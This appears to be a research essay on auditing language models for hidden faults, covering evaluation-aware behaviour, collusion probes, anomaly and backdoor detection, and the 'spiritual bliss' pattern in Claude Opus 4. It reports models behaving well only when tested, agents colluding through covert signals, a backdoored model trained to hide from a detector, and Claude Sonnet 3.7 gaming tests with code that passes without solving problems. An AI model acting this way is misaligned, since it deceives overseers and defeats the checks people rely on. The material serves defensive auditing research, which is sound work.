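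*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a general version of the problem. If a model can condition its behaviour on signs of a test, no finite set of behavioural tests can distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that does so only when it detects a test. As an example, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model that complied perfectly when the prompt made the evaluation explicit but not when it only implied one.

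Santos-Grueiro suggests using internal signals to tell such models apart. This works only if the hidden disposition leaves a trace in the activations while it is dormant, since a probe reads the activations on the prompts the auditor runs. If a fault appears on one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 random prompts has only about a 1% chance of including one that triggers it. A 95% chance would take about three million prompts.

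**A targeted audit can miss several weak signs that are significant together.** Suppose four AI agents secretly cooperate, and each scores 1.5 standard errors on a deception probe, below the cut-off of 1.64. If the scores are independent, their sum divided by √4 is 3.0 standard errors, which passes. But combining scores can also hide a signal. If one agent out of 16 scores 4.0 and the others average zero, the combined score is typically 1.0, which fails. Testing each agent separately with a Bonferroni correction would catch that agent.

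An auditor who doesn't know how many agents are colluding therefore can't know which test is better. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that no known test is the most powerful in every such case. In their own experiments, no single method was best throughout.

One of their experiments used blackjack games in which agents shared information about the cards through innocent-looking public signals. Claude Sonnet, reading the transcripts, caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs, even after seeing examples from the probes' training data. The best way of combining the agents' probe scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four models. These agents had been instructed to collude, and the detectors transferred only partly to settings where collusion emerged without instructions. In one of those settings,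 agents stated that they were coordinating in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

### Anomaly detection on internals

An auditor can also look for unlisted faults by using mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags departures from a model's normal processing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, proposed the method in 2022.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The predicted images are the same whether the diamond is still there or a thief has tampered with the cameras to make it look that way. If researchers can explain how the model arrives at its predictions on trusted examples, in which the diamond did stay in the vault, they can check whether the same explanation holds for each new case. They don't need to anticipate how a thief might tamper with the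 cameras.

ARC distinguishes mechanistic anomaly detection from looking for strange inputs, because a model can process an ordinary input abnormally or a strange input normally. The proposal depends on a precise definition of an explanation, which ARC didn't yet have, so experiments have mostly used statistics instead. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations are from the average on trusted inputs. It amounts to the energy test applied to a single input and is just as sensitive to errors in the covariance.

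Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and an anomaly detector flagged the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.94. But the trusted prompts all contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by responding to its absence.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the task harder by using 16 names for each kind of behaviour. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the reliable names and tested them on hard questions with new names. Detection got worse or failed to improve on all but one dataset. The table gives the average AUROC across datasets for some of the detectors they tried.

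| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Isolation from the nearest trusted activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| The same, using estimates of how components affect the answer | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Number of active SAE features never seen on trusted inputs | Not reported | 0.737 |
| Probe trained on common misconceptions | 0.642 | Not reported |

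The misconception probe tests a specific hypothesis, which was plausible because the models were giving false answers. It still did worse than detectors that had no template. It was useful for questions about which hemisphere a city is in but slightly worse than chance on addition, where a model can make errors unrelated to common misconceptions.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Several detectors separated the two kinds of behaviour perfectly on addition, but on sentiment classification the average AUROC across detectors on Llama was only 0.528, even though the model had learned to behave differently for the two sets of names. Running several detectors doesn't help much, because most activation-based detectors made nearly the same distinctions.

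Knowing how a model has changed makes the task easier. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, compare a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original. They take the 20 directions that changed most in two weight matrices from each layer. They then record how strongly ordinary inputs align with each direction and flag any input whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far.

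If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the nth input has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new maximum or minimum in a given direction. The false positive rate for t directions is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 such directions, so the rate is at most about 1% after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can be lower because one input may set new records in several directions at once.

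The method flagged 93% to 100% of the inputs containing the trigger in nine setups with planted *backdoors* (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off), with false positive rates below 1%. It was less reliable for topics that researchers had trained a model to forget, catching 36% to 95% of questions about them. In commercial models, it also revealed undocumented training priorities, including writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

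Those figures are for a monitor that can examine the triggering input when someone uses it. ARC expects this to be far easier than finding a backdoor before anyone has triggered it, which is what auditors usually have to do.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) attempt open-ended discovery in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then compare the copy with the suspect on 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the activations differ.

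One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't trigger this behaviour, but the activations on them still differed by 6.1 standard deviations more than on typical prompts. An auditor reading down the ranking could have guessed what to test next.

Across eight models with backdoors, prompts containing the trigger scored from 7 to 205 standard deviations above normal. An auditor wouldn't have those prompts, so the scores for prompts that resemble the trigger without activating the backdoor matter more. These near misses scored above the researchers' 5% cut-off for six of the eight models. That cut-off would flag about 26 of the 518 groups of prompts by chance, so a person still has to investigate the flagged groups. The researchers also wrote a few of the groups by hand to be close to the triggers,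 which makes the test easier than a real audit.

The method largely missed a Chinese model's possible censorship of political topics, and it can't find an arbitrary password that has no similar prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st in the ranking while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. They argue that this training can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but a backdoor that works half the time could still be dangerous. They warn that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

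### Why unusual and harmful differ

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees in which some agents received a secret instruction to steer the vote. Other agents received the same instruction but refused to follow it. The instruction was unusual in both cases, but only following it was harmful. An anomaly detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

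Rose and colleagues' probe design had the same problem. It couldn't tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46), so its near-perfect scores on instructed collusion may be weak evidence of whether an agent has decided to collude.

Mohsin and Rahman had to name the decision to collude as a hypothesis before they could detect it. They gave agents identical prompts, let each choose whether to join in, and trained a probe on the choices. With the instruction removed from the context, the probe separated agents that joined from agents that refused with an AUROC of 0.73. It was still a weak monitor, catching only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

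Anomaly detection can also miss harmful behaviour that is common. If a model flatters users in most conversations, a sample of its ordinary activations will include flattery, and the detector will treat it as normal. Haselhorst and colleagues exclude such behaviour from their method's scope because the clean model would learn to copy it. Anomaly detection is therefore best suited to rare faults that occur only on particular inputs, and it needs trusted examples without the fault.

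### The "spiritual bliss" pattern in Claude Opus 4

Broad searches can turn up behaviour that nobody would have thought to test for. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025), which reports its tests of the new models, describes conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that were given no task. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then turned to mutual gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages that stood for silence.

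The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 transcripts of 30-turn conversations, about 96 times each on average. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic calls this behaviour a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, and had neither trained the model for it nor expected it.

Once someone had noticed the pattern, a handful of new conversations would be enough to confirm an effect this strong. The difficult step was running long conversations between two copies of the model and reading what they wrote. The setting also mattered, because when the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase began.

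The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated alignment tests, including ones that gave the model harmful tasks. In one, the model went from planning a criminal network to writing short lines of Buddhist-style verse. It is unclear whether this drift is a fault, because nothing is lost when the model abandons a harmful plan, but the same drift during a legitimate task would be a failure. Anthropic found the pattern by reading transcripts, so the finding is evidence for broad search in general but not for searching a model's internals.

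### How to divide effort between search and confirmation

In the original coverage example, 60 of the faulty models that pass have a listed fault that the tests missed, and 380 have an unlisted one. A search that found 16% of the unlisted faults would therefore lower the risk as much as perfect tests for every listed fault. This assumes the auditor confirms the search's leads on fresh data, so that sound models still pass. Agents auditing models with planted faults have often found more than 16% of the faults, although they knew there was something to find.

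However, the calculation treats all serious faults as equally bad. Some known threats, such as sabotage of safety research, could do far more harm than a typical unlisted fault. If listed faults are on average more than about six times as harmful as unlisted ones (380/60), the listed faults that the audit misses account for more of the expected harm than the unlisted faults it misses. Improving the targeted tests is then the higher priority if both kinds of fault take equal effort to find.

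Targeted tests also have practical advantages for known, high-stakes threats. A developer can decide in advance how to respond to a positive result, run the test on every new version with little effort, and compare the results. A search that relies on a person's judgement is harder to repeat consistently.

The case for search is stronger for new kinds of models. Auditors base their lists and templates on faults in earlier models, so both coverage and power are likely to fall. For example, systems of cooperating agents can collude in ways that tests of a single model would never reveal. If coverage is only 30%, 665 of the 695 faulty models that pass have an unlisted fault, and listed faults would have to be about 22 times as harmful as unlisted ones to account for more of the expected harm.

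More access to the model doesn't necessarily make up for a gap in the list. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on four language models while varying the access, data and computing power available to the auditor. For familiar kinds of lie, access to the hidden layer nearest the output mattered most, and further layers added little. For kinds of lie absent from the training data, more access sometimes didn't help, but more computing power still did.

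Nanda's team found sparse autoencoders better for exploring than for detecting known concepts, but it limits how long it explores. After about two weeks, the team looks for an objective task that can show whether it has found anything true and useful, and changes direction if it hasn't.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 often wrote code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, it built classifiers to detect this behaviour during training and also ran open-ended investigations to find other ways the models might game their tasks.

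When an open-ended search finds a serious fault, auditors can add it to the list of hypotheses for the next audit. The search is also one of the few sources of evidence about the list's coverage. If it keeps finding serious faults that weren't on the list, auditors should lower their estimate of coverage and trust earlier clean results less. Finding nothing new is weaker evidence that coverage is high, because the search may have missed the same faults as the list.
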